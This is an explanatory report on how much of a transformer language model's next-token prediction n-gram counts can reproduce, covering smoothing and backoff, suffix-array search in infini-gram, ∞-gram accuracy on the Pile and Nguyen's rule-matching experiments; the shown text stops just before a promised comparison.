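# How much of language model prediction n-gram statistics explain

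## N-gram models, transformers and what it means to explain a prediction

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each possible next word of a text. The simplest kind, the n-gram model, gets these probabilities by counting which words followed the same few words in a body of text, called a corpus. The large language models behind current chatbots are transformers, a type of neural network, and they predict text far better than n-gram models do. But most of their training also consists of learning to predict the next word in a very large corpus. This raises the question of how much of a transformer's predictions could be reproduced using only counts from its training corpus.

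If n-gram counts reproduced a language model's predictions, they would fully account for its competence, including whatever looked like grammar or knowledge in its output. Any predictions they failed to reproduce would show where to look for another explanation. The question also matters in practice. Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, points out that heavy reliance on training statistics makes models brittle and perpetuates biases in the training text, and that performance on many tasks correlates with how often the relevant material occurs in it. Anyone who understood that dependence could choose training data better.

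### Predicting from counts

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The tokens that come before the one to predict are its context, and a model's output for a context is a next-token distribution: a probability for every token in the vocabulary, with all of them adding up to 1. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens (a unigram has one, a bigram two, a trigram three). An n-gram model ignores everything in the context except the last n−1 tokens. Write *c* for those tokens and *w* for a candidate next token. The prediction is then

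P(*w* | *c*) = count(*c* followed by *w*) / count(*c*)

A corpus made up of the phrases "the dog slept", "the dog ate", "the cat slept" and "the tired cat slept" has 13 tokens and a vocabulary of six words. To predict the word after "dog", a bigram model counts the words that follow "dog" in the corpus. "Slept" and "ate" each follow it once, so the model gives each a probability of 1/2. Only "slept" follows "cat", so after "cat" the model gives "slept" a probability of 1.

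The method dates back to at least 1913, when the Russian mathematician A. A. Markov sorted the first 20,000 letters of Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin* into vowels and consonants by hand. According to American Scientist's *First Links in the Markov Chain* (2013), he found 8,638 vowels. If neighbouring letters were independent, there would have been about 3,731 pairs of adjacent vowels, but he counted only 1,104, which shows that knowing one letter helps a good deal in predicting the next.

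Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, applied the idea to words and used it to generate text. To get a sample with realistic word pairs, he opened a book at random, picked a word, opened the book somewhere else, read on until that word came up again, and wrote down the word after it. One sample includes "frontal attack on an English writer that the character of this point". Shannon noticed that such samples hold together over about twice the span used to make them, which is a reason for caution about treating fluent output as evidence of something deeper. He stopped at word pairs because the labour became "enormous at the next stage".

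A few years later Shannon, in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*, measured how much each extra letter of context helps. He used conditional entropy, the average uncertainty about the next letter that remains when a predictor makes perfect use of the preceding ones. For English it fell from 4.14 bits with no preceding letters to 3.56 with one and about 3.3 with two (one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss). A human subject who knew the preceding 100 letters guessed the next one correctly on the first try 80 times out of 100. Shannon also proved that extra context never makes an ideal predictor worse.

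Linguists mostly turned away from this work after Noam Chomsky argued, from 1956 on, that such processes could not be a complete model of human grammatical knowledge. Speech recognition researchers revived it in the 1970s, when groups at IBM and Carnegie Mellon independently got n-gram models to work (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026, *N-gram Language Models*). By then machines did the counting, but sparsity was still a problem, and faster machines do not solve it.

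In the toy corpus, the pair "tired dog" never occurs, so the formula gives 0/0 for that context and makes no prediction, although any reader of English could make one. Real corpora have the same gaps. Shakespeare's works contain 884,647 words, 29,066 of them distinct, which makes about 844 million different bigrams and 7×10^17 different 4-grams possible. Nearly all of those counts have to be zero. When Jurafsky and Martin generated text from a 4-gram model of Shakespeare, one of the sentences was "It cannot be but so", which comes directly from *King John*. Only six different tokens follow "It cannot be" in Shakespeare. A longer context keeps information that a shorter one discards, but it leaves almost nothing to count.

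The usual remedies are backoff and smoothing. Backoff uses a shorter context when the longer one has no counts. For "tired dog", the model drops "tired", looks up "dog", and again gives "slept" and "ate" a probability of 1/2 each.

Classical backoff also applies when the context exists but one particular continuation is missing. In the toy corpus, "the" never follows "dog", so the model would fall back on the overall frequency of "the", which is 4/13. Doing this for every missing word makes the six probabilities add up to about 1.69 instead of 1. A proper backoff model therefore discounts the counts it does have and reassigns the freed probability to the missing words. The ∞-gram model in *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) always uses the longest ending of the context found in the corpus. It avoids the problem because it shortens the context only when the context itself is absent.

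Smoothing moves some probability from continuations that occur to ones that don't. The crudest version adds one to every count. After "tired dog", this raises every count from zero to one, so each of the six words gets probability 1/6 and "the" is as likely as "slept". Interpolation does better by averaging the predictions from contexts of different lengths. Each method's predictions for "tired dog" are below, along with those of an invented transformer used later.

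| Predictor | "slept" | "ate" | the other four words together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trigram counts alone | undefined | undefined | undefined |
| Trigram counts, add one | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.667 |
| Backoff to "dog" | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Half "dog", half overall frequency | 0.365 | 0.288 | 0.346 |
| Invented transformer | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

Kneser and Ney (1995), in *Improved backing-off for M-gram language modeling*, saw that a word's overall frequency is a poor fallback, and proposed distributions designed for backing off. In the version that became widely used, a word's fallback probability depends on how many different words it has followed, not on how often it occurs. "The" is the most common word in the toy corpus but never follows another word, so a Kneser-Ney fallback gives it zero probability. Chen and Goodman (1998), in *An Empirical Study of Smoothing Techniques for Language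 Modeling*, compared the main methods at length, and a modified version of Kneser-Ney became the standard baseline.

Larger training corpora then made some of this refinement less important. Brants, Popat and colleagues (2007), in *Large Language Models in Machine Translation*, trained n-gram models on up to 2 trillion tokens, with up to 300 billion n-grams. Their method, Stupid Backoff, skips discounting. It multiplies the shorter context's score by a fixed factor (0.4 worked well), so the scores don't add up to 1. As the corpus grew, the method's quality approached that of Kneser-Ney.

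### What a transformer does with the same text

A transformer turns each token of the context into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention updates every token's vector with information from earlier tokens, giving some much more weight than others. A small neural network then transforms each vector separately. After the last layer, the vector at the final position is used to compute the next-token distribution. The transformer's adjustable numbers start out random. Training then runs the transformer on stretches of the corpus, compares each predicted distribution with the actual next token, and adjusts these numbers slightly to give that token more probability. This reduces the loss, which is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability given to the actual next token. The trained transformer contains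 only the adjusted numbers, with no table of counts.

Jurafsky and Martin name two problems with n-grams that this design solves. The number of entries in an n-gram table grows exponentially with n, and an n-gram model can apply what it learned in training only where the same words recur. A neural network gives similar vectors to words that occur in similar contexts. In the toy corpus, both "dog" and "cat" come after "the" and before "slept". A network with similar vectors for the two could use "the tired cat slept" to raise the probability of "slept" after "tired dog", which is why the invented transformer in the table favors "slept". Plain backoff to "dog" can't use the phrase about the cat.

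The training objective also pulls the network's predictions towards the counts. "The dog" occurs twice, once before "slept" and once before "ate", and the average loss over those two places is lowest when each word gets a probability of 1/2. Nguyen makes the general point that the more often a context occurs in the training data, the harder training pushes the prediction towards the count ratio for that whole context. A match on a very common context is therefore roughly what we should expect from any well-trained network, however it works inside. A match on a rare or new context would be informative, and almost every long context is new.

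### Measuring a match

Accuracy is how often a predictor's first choice is the token that came next in the text. Top-1 agreement is how often two predictors have the same first choice, right or wrong. The two are easy to confuse, partly because of the wording in the literature. Liu and colleagues, for example, use "agreement" for the match between their n-gram predictions and human-written text, which this report calls accuracy.

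A predictor can match the text as often as a model does and still make different predictions from the model. Suppose both have an accuracy of 60%. They could be right on the same tokens and make identical mistakes on the rest, for an agreement of 100%. Or they could be right together on only 20% of the tokens and disagree on all the others, for an agreement of 20%.

Nguyen's experiments, which matched each prediction of a small transformer to the closest of several hundred count-based rules, show both sorts of divergence. In a children's story that read "Roxy loved to climb", the transformer and the rule both wrongly ranked "play" first in place of "climb". Where a text read "She climbed", the rule correctly ranked "climb" first, while the transformer ranked "would" first. Over about 22,000 tokens, the best-fitting rule's first choice matched the transformer's 78% of the time, but the transformer's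 first choice was correct only 69.6% of the time. At least 8% of the tokens must therefore be shared mistakes, which a rule can reproduce only by resembling this particular model, not by predicting English well.

Top-1 agreement compares only first choices, so it can miss how similar two distributions are. If one predictor gives two words probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 and another gives them 0.49 and 0.51, the top-1 agreement is zero although the distributions are almost the same. The measure also needs a rule for ties. For "tired dog", backoff ranks "slept" and "ate" joint first, while the invented transformer ranks only "slept" first. Nguyen's formula divides the number of shared first choices by the number of distinct first choices across both predictors, which gives an agreement of 1/2 here.

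Variational distance compares whole distributions by taking half the sum of the absolute differences between the two probabilities for each token. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. The distance between backoff and the invented transformer is half of 0.20 + 0.25 + 0.05, or 0.25, so a quarter of the probability would have to move to turn one prediction into the other.

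The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is more common in machine learning. For distributions *p* and *q* it is the sum, over all tokens, of *p* × log(*p*/*q*), and it measures the extra loss from predicting with *q* when the tokens follow *p*. Its value depends on which distribution comes first. With backoff as *p* and the transformer as *q*, the example gives about 0.18 nats (natural-log units). Swapping them makes the divergence infinite, because the transformer gives some probability to words that have zero probability under backoff. Count-based predictions are full of zeros, so infinite values come up constantly. Nguyen prefers variational distance for this reason and because it is bounded, which keeps a few extreme tokens from dominating the average.

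Loss and perplexity both measure a model's predictions against the actual text. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, and a perplexity of 100 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 100 equally likely tokens. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, models trained on 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* had a perplexity on new articles of 962 for unigrams, 170 for bigrams and 109 for trigrams. Two models can have the same perplexity but distribute their errors quite differently across tokens, so equal loss is weaker evidence of similarity than a small distance between their predictions at each token.

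Correlation is an even looser measure. It ranges from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line when plotted against each other, such as the probabilities from a model and from counts across many contexts. R² is the share of the variation in one quantity that a fitted formula accounts for using the other. For a straight line, it is the square of the correlation. Neither measure requires the two quantities to be equal. If a model gave certain tokens exactly half the probability that the counts do, the correlation over those tokens would be 1. A high R² therefore shows that counts are informative about a model's behaviour, even if they don't reproduce it.

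### Three claims behind "it is just n-grams"

People who say a language model is just n-grams could be making any of three claims, and evidence for one may not support the others.

The weakest is that counts describe the outputs, meaning that for each prediction some count-based rule comes close to it. Nguyen says explicitly that the 78% figure supports a description of this kind and not an explanation, because the rule is chosen after looking at the transformer's prediction. With enough rules to choose from, one can fit closely by chance. For "tired dog" in the toy corpus, looking up "dog" puts "slept" and "ate" first. Looking up "tired" followed by any word puts "slept" first. Looking up "tired" alone gives "cat", and overall frequency gives "the". Together, those four rules can match four of the six words in the vocabulary, whatever the model does. Chance matches are much rarer in a real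 vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, so a good description does carry information. How much depends on the number of rules and how much their predictions differ.

A stronger claim is that n-gram counts predict the model's outputs in advance. This requires fixing the whole procedure, including which context to look up and when to shorten it, before seeing what the model does. Any single backoff scheme meets this requirement, and so does the ∞-gram model. Nguyen also uses "explanation" in this sense, to mean being able to say beforehand why and when a particular rule will fit. If such a procedure worked nearly everywhere, a lookup in the training corpus could replace the model with almost no noticeable difference.

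Even that would not show that the network computes counts, which is a third claim, about mechanism. A network could give "slept" a high probability after "tired dog" because part of it stores what followed particular word pairs, or because it represents tiredness as something that leads to sleep, and the probability could be the same either way. Conversely, a network may use n-gram statistics internally while later layers add so much that the final prediction looks nothing like the counts. To test the mechanism, researchers have to find parts of the network that respond to specific n-grams and check whether disabling them changes the predictions.

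A fourth claim, that language models are Markov chains, is sometimes confused with the other three. It is true but trivial. A Markov chain is a process in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present state. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) proves that any model that predicts the next token from a limited window of text is formally a Markov chain. The state is the entire contents of the window. Each new token produces a new state, and once the window is full, the oldest token drops out. The proof assumes nothing about how the model arrives at its probabilities, so it applies to a transformer, an n-gram model, and even a program that writes flawless mathematical proofs within a fixed window.

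Zekri and colleagues reasonably use the equivalence to study long-run behaviour and generalisation, but their figures show why it has nothing to do with counting. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was trained on about 5×10^11 tokens, while the corresponding chain has about 10^9632 possible transitions. Almost none of these transitions appear in the corpus, so GPT-3 must get their probabilities from something other than counts of the exact window.

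## Predicting text from the longest match in a trillion-token corpus

Brants and colleagues' 2007 model covered 2 trillion tokens but, like most large n-gram models, stopped at 5-grams because of storage limits. Liu and colleagues estimate that a table of all the 5-grams in a 1.4-trillion-token corpus would take up 28 TB of disk space, and such tables grow almost exponentially with n. A 5-gram model uses only four tokens of context, which makes it a weak comparison for a transformer that uses thousands. Infini-gram, the search engine that Liu and colleagues built, avoids the storage limit by keeping the corpus in a form that lets it count sequences of any length on request, instead of storing the counts in advance.

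### Counting with a sorted list of positions

That form is a suffix array. A suffix of a string is everything from some position to the end, so the string "aabaca" has six of them. Here they are in alphabetical order, with the letters of the string numbered from 1:

| Row | Starting position | Suffix |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 6 | a |
| 2 | 1 | aabaca |
| 3 | 2 | abaca |
| 4 | 4 | aca |
| 5 | 3 | baca |
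| 6 | 5 | ca |

The suffix array is the middle column: 6, 1, 2, 4, 3, 5. A program doesn't have to store the suffixes, because it can read each one from its starting position in the string.

Each occurrence of a pattern in the string begins a different suffix, and sorting puts suffixes with the same beginning next to each other. To count "a", a program only has to find the first and last rows that begin with "a", which it can do by binary search. To find the last match, it starts in the middle, at row 3. "Abaca" begins with "a", so the last match is at row 3 or later. The middle of the remaining rows is row 5, "baca", which sorts after anything that begins with "a", so the last match is before row 5. Row 4, "aca", begins with "a", so it is the last match. A similar search of the rows above row 3 finds the first match at row 1, so "a" occurs four times.

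Each step halves the number of rows left to check, so doubling the length of the string adds only one step. Finding one end of a block among a trillion suffixes takes about 40 steps.

Infini-gram does the same with tokens in place of letters. It stores each token in two bytes and each position in five, so the index for the 1.4-trillion-token corpus takes up 10 TB. A single machine with 128 processors built that index in about two days. Counting how often a sequence occurs takes less than 20 milliseconds on average, and a sequence of 1,000 tokens takes no longer than one of five. Liu and colleagues indexed four corpora with 5 trillion tokens in total, which contain at least 2 quadrillion different n-grams.

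The search also returns the positions of the matches, so a user can open the documents behind a count. In one query, "Artificial Intelligence, A Modern" turned up 42 times, and the next token was "Approach" every time. (It is the title of a textbook.)

### The ∞-gram model

The ∞-gram model uses as much of the context as the corpus allows. Write *s* for the longest ending of the context that occurs in the corpus at least once. The probability of a next token *w* is then

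P(*w* | context) = count(*s* followed by *w*) / count(*s*)

The effective n of a prediction is one plus the length of *s*. It varies from token to token, whereas an ordinary n-gram model fixes n in advance.

In the toy corpus from the previous section ("the dog slept", "the dog ate", "the cat slept", "the tired cat slept"), the longest match for "the tired dog" is "dog", so the effective n is 2 and the prediction is the same as with plain backoff. The context "the tired" occurs in full once, before "cat", so the effective n is 3 and "cat" gets a probability of 1. Liu and colleagues call an estimate like this one sparse because the matched context has only one continuation in the corpus.

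Infini-gram can find *s* without trying every length, because if a sequence occurs in the corpus, so does every ending of it. It tries endings of the prompt, doubling the length each time, until one doesn't occur in the corpus. A binary search between the last two lengths then finds the longest ending that does occur.

The probabilities add up to 1 without discounting because *s* depends only on the context, so the same *s* is used for every candidate next token *w*. Each occurrence of *s* is followed by exactly one token, if a document's end marker counts as a token. Summing count(*s* followed by *w*) over every possible *w* therefore gives count(*s*), and dividing by count(*s*) gives 1. Classical backoff needs discounting because its choice of context also depends on *w*.

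The model gives zero probability to any token that never follows *s*, however reasonable that token is. After "the tired", for example, the toy model gives "dog" zero probability. If even one such token appears in the actual text, the model's perplexity is infinite. Liu and colleagues therefore measured accuracy instead of perplexity when they evaluated the ∞-gram model by itself.

### Results on human-written text

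Liu and colleagues ran the test on the Pile, a public collection of text from 22 sources, including web pages, medical papers, court opinions, emails and computer code. They searched for matches in the Pile's training set, which had 360 billion tokens after they removed documents that overlapped heavily with the test text. The test text came from the Pile's validation set, which its makers had held back from training. They took 50 documents from each source and kept up to 1,024 tokens of each, or about 50,000 tokens per source.

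| Predictor and tokens | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| 5-gram model, all tokens | 29% |
| ∞-gram model, all tokens | 47% |
| ∞-gram model, effective n of 16 or more | above 75% |
| ∞-gram model, only one continuation in the corpus | 75% |
| ∞-gram model, only one continuation and effective n of 14 or more | above 80% |

The median effective n was 7 and the mean 9.1, so a typical prediction used a match of six tokens. More than 90% of the tokens had an effective n of at least 5, so with a corpus this large, the 5-gram model rarely lacks counts for its four tokens of context. Its weakness is that it discards earlier tokens, even though the corpus often contains a longer match.

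The scoring may explain some of the gap between 29% and 47%. Finding the model's first choice is relatively slow, so Liu and colleagues looked up only the probability of the token that actually came next, and counted a success if it was above 0.5. A token with a probability above 0.5 must be the model's first choice, but a first choice can have a probability of 0.5 or less. After "the" in the toy corpus, "dog" is the first choice with a probability of exactly 0.5, so it would count as a miss even if it came next. The 47% is therefore a lower bound on accuracy, though Liu and colleagues say the true figure is only slightly higher. The rule probably lowers the 5-gram model's score more, because the probability is split among more continuations after a short context.

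Sparse estimates lose nothing this way, since they give the right token a probability of either 1 or 0. They covered more than half of all tokens, and at 75% accuracy they must account for about four fifths of the lookup's successes. On the remaining tokens, where the corpus contained more than one continuation, the lookup gave the right token a probability above one half less than a fifth of the time. Sparse estimates were still wrong a quarter of the time, so the lookup gave a probability of zero to at least one in eight of all the tokens tested.

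The lookup is good at completing words, common phrases and names that have already begun. Given the start of "hippopotamus", it supplies the rest. It predicts "in" after "born" and "inity College" after "educated at Tr". It does much worse on the first token of a name, where the text has to state a fact. Liu and colleagues attribute this to too little context, which makes sense because the school someone attended depends on who the person is, and a match of six tokens often won't reach back to the person's name. If it does, the corpus must contain nearly the same statement about the same person.

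In an appendix to the same paper, Liu and colleagues mention evidence that seems to point the other way. They report, without giving figures, that on LAMA, a test of factual recall, the ∞-gram model can greatly outperform Llama-2 70B, the largest of a family of models that Meta released in 2023. The two remarks may be compatible because LAMA's questions are short statements with a word missing. A short statement of a well-known fact has a fair chance of occurring word for word in 360 billion tokens, while in running text the same fact usually comes up in a sentence nobody has written before.

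### Long matches and copied text

Accuracy may rise with effective n for two reasons, and the results behind the 75% figure don't separate them. One is that more context makes counts more reliable, in which case an even larger corpus would keep raising accuracy. The other is that a long match may be a sign of copying. A token can have an effective n of 16 only if the 15 tokens before it appear in a row somewhere in the corpus, which happens often in licences, quotations, form letters and reused code. A text that has repeated 15 tokens of a licence will probably repeat the next one too.

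Removing overlapping documents only partly prevents contamination. Liu and colleagues discarded a training document if at least 80% of its 13-grams occurred in the evaluation text. This removed 1.3 million of the 211 million documents, and about three quarters of those removed were code from GitHub. Because the rule measures the share of the *training* document that overlaps, it would keep a web page that reprints an entire test article and adds as much text of its own, since only about 50% of the page would overlap. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no obvious place to draw the line, since an identical sentence may be contamination or the kind of quotation a predictor would meet in real use.

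A long match can also rest on a single document. If *s* occurs only once, the lookup gives a probability of 1 to the token that follows it there. Liu and colleagues sorted the tokens by both effective n and the number of occurrences of *s*, and found that the number of occurrences didn't make much difference to accuracy, though one would expect predictions from a single occurrence to be less reliable than those from hundreds.

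So the lookup loses little by relying on one document, but this affects what we can conclude from the 47%. Copying the next word from a single source is closer to finding a quotation than to estimating a frequency, even though the formula is the same. People who say that n-gram statistics predict almost half of all text are counting both kinds of prediction.

The 47% also depends on the test text. Liu and colleagues took equal numbers of documents from all 22 sources, so chat logs from a Linux support channel, which make up a tiny part of the Pile, influenced the result about as much as web pages did.

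*Interpretable Next-token Prediction via the Generalized Induction Head* (Kim, Mantena and colleagues, 2024) introduces a predictor that looks for similar passages within the prompt, and uses infini-gram as a baseline. Unlike the original infini-gram evaluation, it scores infini-gram's actual first choice. Accuracy was 49.2% on the Pile's validation set, close to the original result, 39.3% on FineWeb, a collection of web pages, and 33.5% on BabyLM, a collection of the sort of language children hear and read. With a much smaller lookup corpus of 10 billion tokens, accuracy on the Pile's validation set was only 27.1%.

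The 49.2% may be slightly too high. Kim and colleagues used the public index of the Pile's training set, which has 383,299,322,520 tokens according to *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026). That is about the size of the full training set, so the index probably still contains the overlapping documents that Liu and colleagues removed.

### Comparing the lookup with Llama-2

These figures all measure how well the lookup predicts human writing, not how often it makes the same prediction as a language model. In one comparison, Liu and colleagues did use a language model, Llama-2. They grouped the actual next tokens by the probability Llama-2 gave them and calculated the lookup's accuracy within each group.

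The lookup's performance was positively but imperfectly correlated with Llama-2's. Almost any two competent predictors would show a positive correlation, because some tokens are easy to predict. For example, "us" is easy to predict after "hippopotam", whether from counts or from knowledge of the word.

Among tokens to which Llama-2 gave a very low probability, the lookup was still right more than 20% of the time, and about 50% of the time where the corpus had a single continuation. Llama-2 can't have been reproducing the lookup in the cases where the lookup was right, because the two predictions were too different. For example, if Llama-2 gave the actual token a probability of 0.05 and the lookup gave it more than 0.5, which is what counts as being right, the variational distance between the two predictions must be greater than 0.45.

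One plausible reason is that a network can't hold all the text. At the usual two bytes per parameter, Llama-2 70B takes up 140 GB, while 360 billion tokens take up 720 GB in infini-gram's index before adding the positions. If a rare passage continues in an arbitrary way, the index contains the exact words, which the model probably hasn't stored. This difference also makes the lookup a useful supplement to a neural model, and that use was Liu and colleagues' main interest in the comparison.

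Llama-2 may instead depart from the counts because it was trained on different text. Meta hasn't published the model's training data, so we can't tell whether it includes all the passages that the lookup found in the Pile. The comparison shows only that Llama-2 departs from counts over the Pile, which may be quite different from counts over its own corpus.

Accuracy figures from Kim and colleagues, who tested Llama-2 7B, the smallest model in the family, on the same three collections, put limits on the agreement. The two predictors disagree wherever one's first choice is right and the other's is wrong, so top-1 agreement can't exceed 100% minus the difference between their accuracies.

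| Test text | Accuracy of the lookup | Accuracy of Llama-2 7B | Highest possible top-1 agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pile validation set | 49.2% | 64.4% | 84.8% |
| FineWeb | 39.3% | 57.1% | 82.2% |
| BabyLM | 33.5% | 62.2% | 71.3% |

The lower limits are very low. On the Pile, the accuracies allow agreement as low as 13.6%, the smallest share of tokens that both models can get right. The true value is surely well inside the range between the lower and upper limits.

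Even at the upper limits, this lookup could not stand in for this model, because it would get at least 15% of first choices wrong on the Pile and 29% on BabyLM. The lookup scores almost 16 percentage points lower on BabyLM than on the Pile, while Llama-2 7B scores about two points lower. The lookup relies on exact matches, and the Pile evidently contains fewer of the phrases in BabyLM. Llama-2 either was trained on more text like BabyLM or depends much less on exact repetition. The first explanation is plausible because its training set of 2 trillion tokens was more than five times the size of the Pile.

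### Larger indexes and a missing experiment

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) made much larger corpora searchable with *Infini-gram mini*, the successor to Infini-gram. They indexed 83 TB of internet text in 99 days on one 128-core machine. Their index takes up 44% as much space as the text, or about 7% as much as an ordinary suffix array index.

The saving comes from an FM-index, which stores only a sample of the suffix array, along with the letter that precedes each suffix, listed in the sorted order of the suffixes. In "aabaca", the four suffixes that begin with "a" are preceded by "c", nothing (the start of the string), "a" and "b". A program can therefore tell that "ca", "aa" and "ba" each occur once without reading the string itself. To count a longer pattern, it starts from the pattern's last letter and repeats this step, moving left one letter at a time. The list of preceding letters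 compresses well, and a program can rebuild the text from it, so the index doesn't need a separate copy.

Searches are slower as a result. Xu and colleagues report that counting a short string takes at most 0.4 seconds, but counting a string of 1,000 characters takes 8 to 25 seconds, depending on the corpus. Infini-gram mini also works on raw bytes instead of tokens. A search for "the cat" would count "the category" too, so the counts don't translate directly into next-token probabilities.

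Xu and colleagues used it for counting and for checking whether test questions for language models occur in web text. They didn't repeat the prediction experiment, but they found heavy contamination, up to 74.2% for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A lookup could do well on contaminated questions just by finding the page that contains them.

Measuring how far a model's predictions follow the longest match would require a model with public training data and an index of exactly that data. One could then run both on new human-written text and compare their predictions token by token. Both have been available since at least 2025. OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, is a family of models with public training data, and Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, built a system that searches all of it for word-for-word matches with the models' output. *Who Put the I in AI?*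 warns that Dolma v1.7, a public corpus with an infini-gram index, only approximates OLMo 2's training data, so its index would not meet this requirement.

Several later studies come close to this experiment. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) uses infini-gram to count n-grams in the models' own training data, but only for n from 1 to 5, and reports correlations. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) uses the ∞-gram model and measures the rank correlation between its probabilities and the language model's. Rank correlation measures how similarly the two order the same items, so it can be high even when the probabilities are very different. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, looked up the most likely next token in eight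 corpora, including an index for OLMo 2 32B, but for tasks in invented languages.

As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published the token-by-token comparison on human-written text for a model with open training data. *Navigating the Ocean of Language Model Training Data* (Liu, 2025), a dissertation on all three search systems by infini-gram's lead developer, includes the original analysis of human-written text but doesn't update it. The nearest substitute is in the original infini-gram paper, which also tested the lookup on text that models generated by always choosing their most likely next token. The lookup was right about as often as on human-written text.

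## Approximating each prediction with the best of several hundred statistical rules

The ∞-gram model uses the longest ending of a context that occurs in the corpus and ignores everything before it. Attention can use a word six places back and skip the five in between. A transformer could therefore rely entirely on counts and still disagree with the ∞-gram model, because the counts were for different parts of the context. To allow for this, Nguyen looked up each context in several hundred different ways and picked the one whose prediction came closest to the transformer's.

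He also trained the transformers himself and counted n-grams in the same text. Llama-2's departures from the Pile may have come from differences between its training data and the Pile, but a mismatch between corpora can't explain any departures here.

### Keep, drop or replace

A rule does one of three things with each token of the context. It keeps the token, drops it, or replaces it with a wildcard (written \*), which stands for any single token. The result is a pattern, and the rule predicts whatever followed that pattern in the training corpus:

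P(*w*) = count(pattern followed by *w*) / count(pattern followed by any token)

When a rule drops a token, it joins the tokens on either side. Dropping "tired" from "the tired dog" gives the pattern "the dog", which matches only where "dog" comes directly after "the". Replacing "tired" with a wildcard gives "the \* dog", which matches "the brown dog" and "the old dog" but not "the dog".

Nguyen modelled these operations loosely on attention. Keeping a token corresponds to attending to it, and dropping a token corresponds to ignoring it. The wildcard stands for a token whose exact identity doesn't matter, such as "tired" where "brown" or "furry" would do as well.

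Take the toy corpus again ("the dog slept", "the dog ate", "the cat slept", "the tired cat slept") and the context "the tired dog". Suppose that this time a transformer gives "slept" a probability of 0.6, "ate" 0.3 and "barked" 0.1. There are 13 different rules for a context of three tokens:

| Pattern | Prediction | Variational distance from the transformer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "the dog"; "dog" | slept 1/2, ate 1/2 | 0.20 |
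| "the \*" | slept 1/2, ate 1/4, cat 1/4 | 0.25 |
| "tired \*"; "the tired \*"; "the \* \*" | slept 1 | 0.40 |
| no context (overall frequency) | the 4/13, slept 3/13, and so on | 0.69 |
| "the" | dog 1/2, cat 1/4, tired 1/4 | 1 |
| "tired"; "the tired" | cat 1 | 1 |
| "the tired dog"; "tired dog"; "the \* dog" | none, because the pattern never occurs | – |

For "the dog", the probabilities differ by 0.1 for "slept", 0.2 for "ate" and 0.1 for "barked", so half their sum is 0.20. For "the \*", the differences are 0.1, 0.05 and 0.1 for the same three words and 0.25 for "cat", so half their sum is 0.25. "The dog" is therefore the optimal rule. It ties with plain "dog", because every "dog" in the corpus follows "the". No rule could get closer than 0.10, since "barked" isn't in the corpus and every rule gives it zero probability.

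Nguyen compared three sets of rules, each with up to seven tokens of context. Rules in the suffix set only shorten the context from the left, as backoff does. Rules in the keep-or-drop set can leave out any tokens, and the full set adds wildcards.

### How many rules there are

With seven tokens of context, the suffix set has eight rules, one for each suffix length from one to seven and one for overall token frequency. The keep-or-drop set has 2^7 = 128 rules, because each token is either kept or dropped. The full set is harder to count because different operations can produce the same pattern. For example, "the tired dog" becomes "the \*" if a rule drops "tired" and replaces "dog" with \*, or if it replaces "tired" and drops "dog".

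Nguyen reports that the full set has 2, 5, 13, 34, 89 and 233 rules for one to six tokens of context, and 378 for seven. The last number seems to be a mistake for 610.

To see why, write *a*(*k*) for the number of patterns whose earliest kept token is the *k*th from the end of the context. (A wildcard before the earliest kept token adds nothing, so every pattern except the empty one starts with a kept token.) If the pattern keeps no other token, it can have from 0 to *k*−1 wildcards after the first, which makes *k* patterns. Otherwise, suppose *g* tokens lie between the first kept token and the next one. The pattern can have from 0 to *g* wildcards in that gap, and the rest of it is one of the *a*(*k*−1−*g*) patterns that start at the next kept token. Adding up the possibilities gives

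*a*(*k*) = *k* + 1·*a*(*k*−1) + 2·*a*(*k*−2) + … + (*k*−1)·*a*(1)

Starting from *a*(1) = 1, the formula gives 3, 8, 21, 55, 144 and 377. The running totals, plus one for overall frequency, are 2, 5, 13, 34, 89, 233 and 610. The first six match the paper, but its seventh number is 378. Since 378 is 377 + 1, Nguyen probably counted the patterns that reach back exactly seven tokens, added overall frequency, and forgot the 232 shorter patterns. This wouldn't change any of his measurements, but each optimal rule was chosen from more rules than the paper suggests.

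### How often the best rule matches

Most of the experiments use TinyStories, a 480-million-token collection of simple children's stories that OpenAI's GPT-4 generated. Even very small models can learn to write in its style. Nguyen trained a transformer with 160 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) on four passes through the collection. He then repeated the work with a 1.4-billion-parameter model and 4.4 billion tokens of Wikipedia. The tests cover about 22,000 tokens from 100 held-out stories and about 20,000 tokens from ten held-out stretches of Wikipedia.

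| Predictor, with up to seven tokens of context | Rules to choose from | TinyStories: top-1 agreement | TinyStories: distance | Wikipedia: top-1 agreement | Wikipedia: distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain backoff | 1 | 56.7% | 0.466 | 43.9% | 0.600 |
| Best suffix rule | 8 | 65.6% | 0.381 | 52.8% | 0.483 |
| Best keep-or-drop rule | 128 | 71.1% | 0.335 | 58.3% | 0.440 |
| Best rule of the full set | 610 | 78.0% | 0.274 | 65.0% | 0.388 |

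Plain backoff here is the ∞-gram model with matches capped at seven tokens. A direct comparison between the full ∞-gram model and a transformer trained on the same text is missing. Plain backoff's scores are the closest available substitute, although the transformers it was compared with are small. On Wikipedia, plain backoff and the transformer have the same top prediction less than half the time.

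The transformers' accuracy was 69.6% on TinyStories and 54.9% on Wikipedia. Shared mistakes must therefore make up at least 8% of the tokens on TinyStories and at least 10% on Wikipedia.

Longer contexts help the best rule far more than they help backoff:

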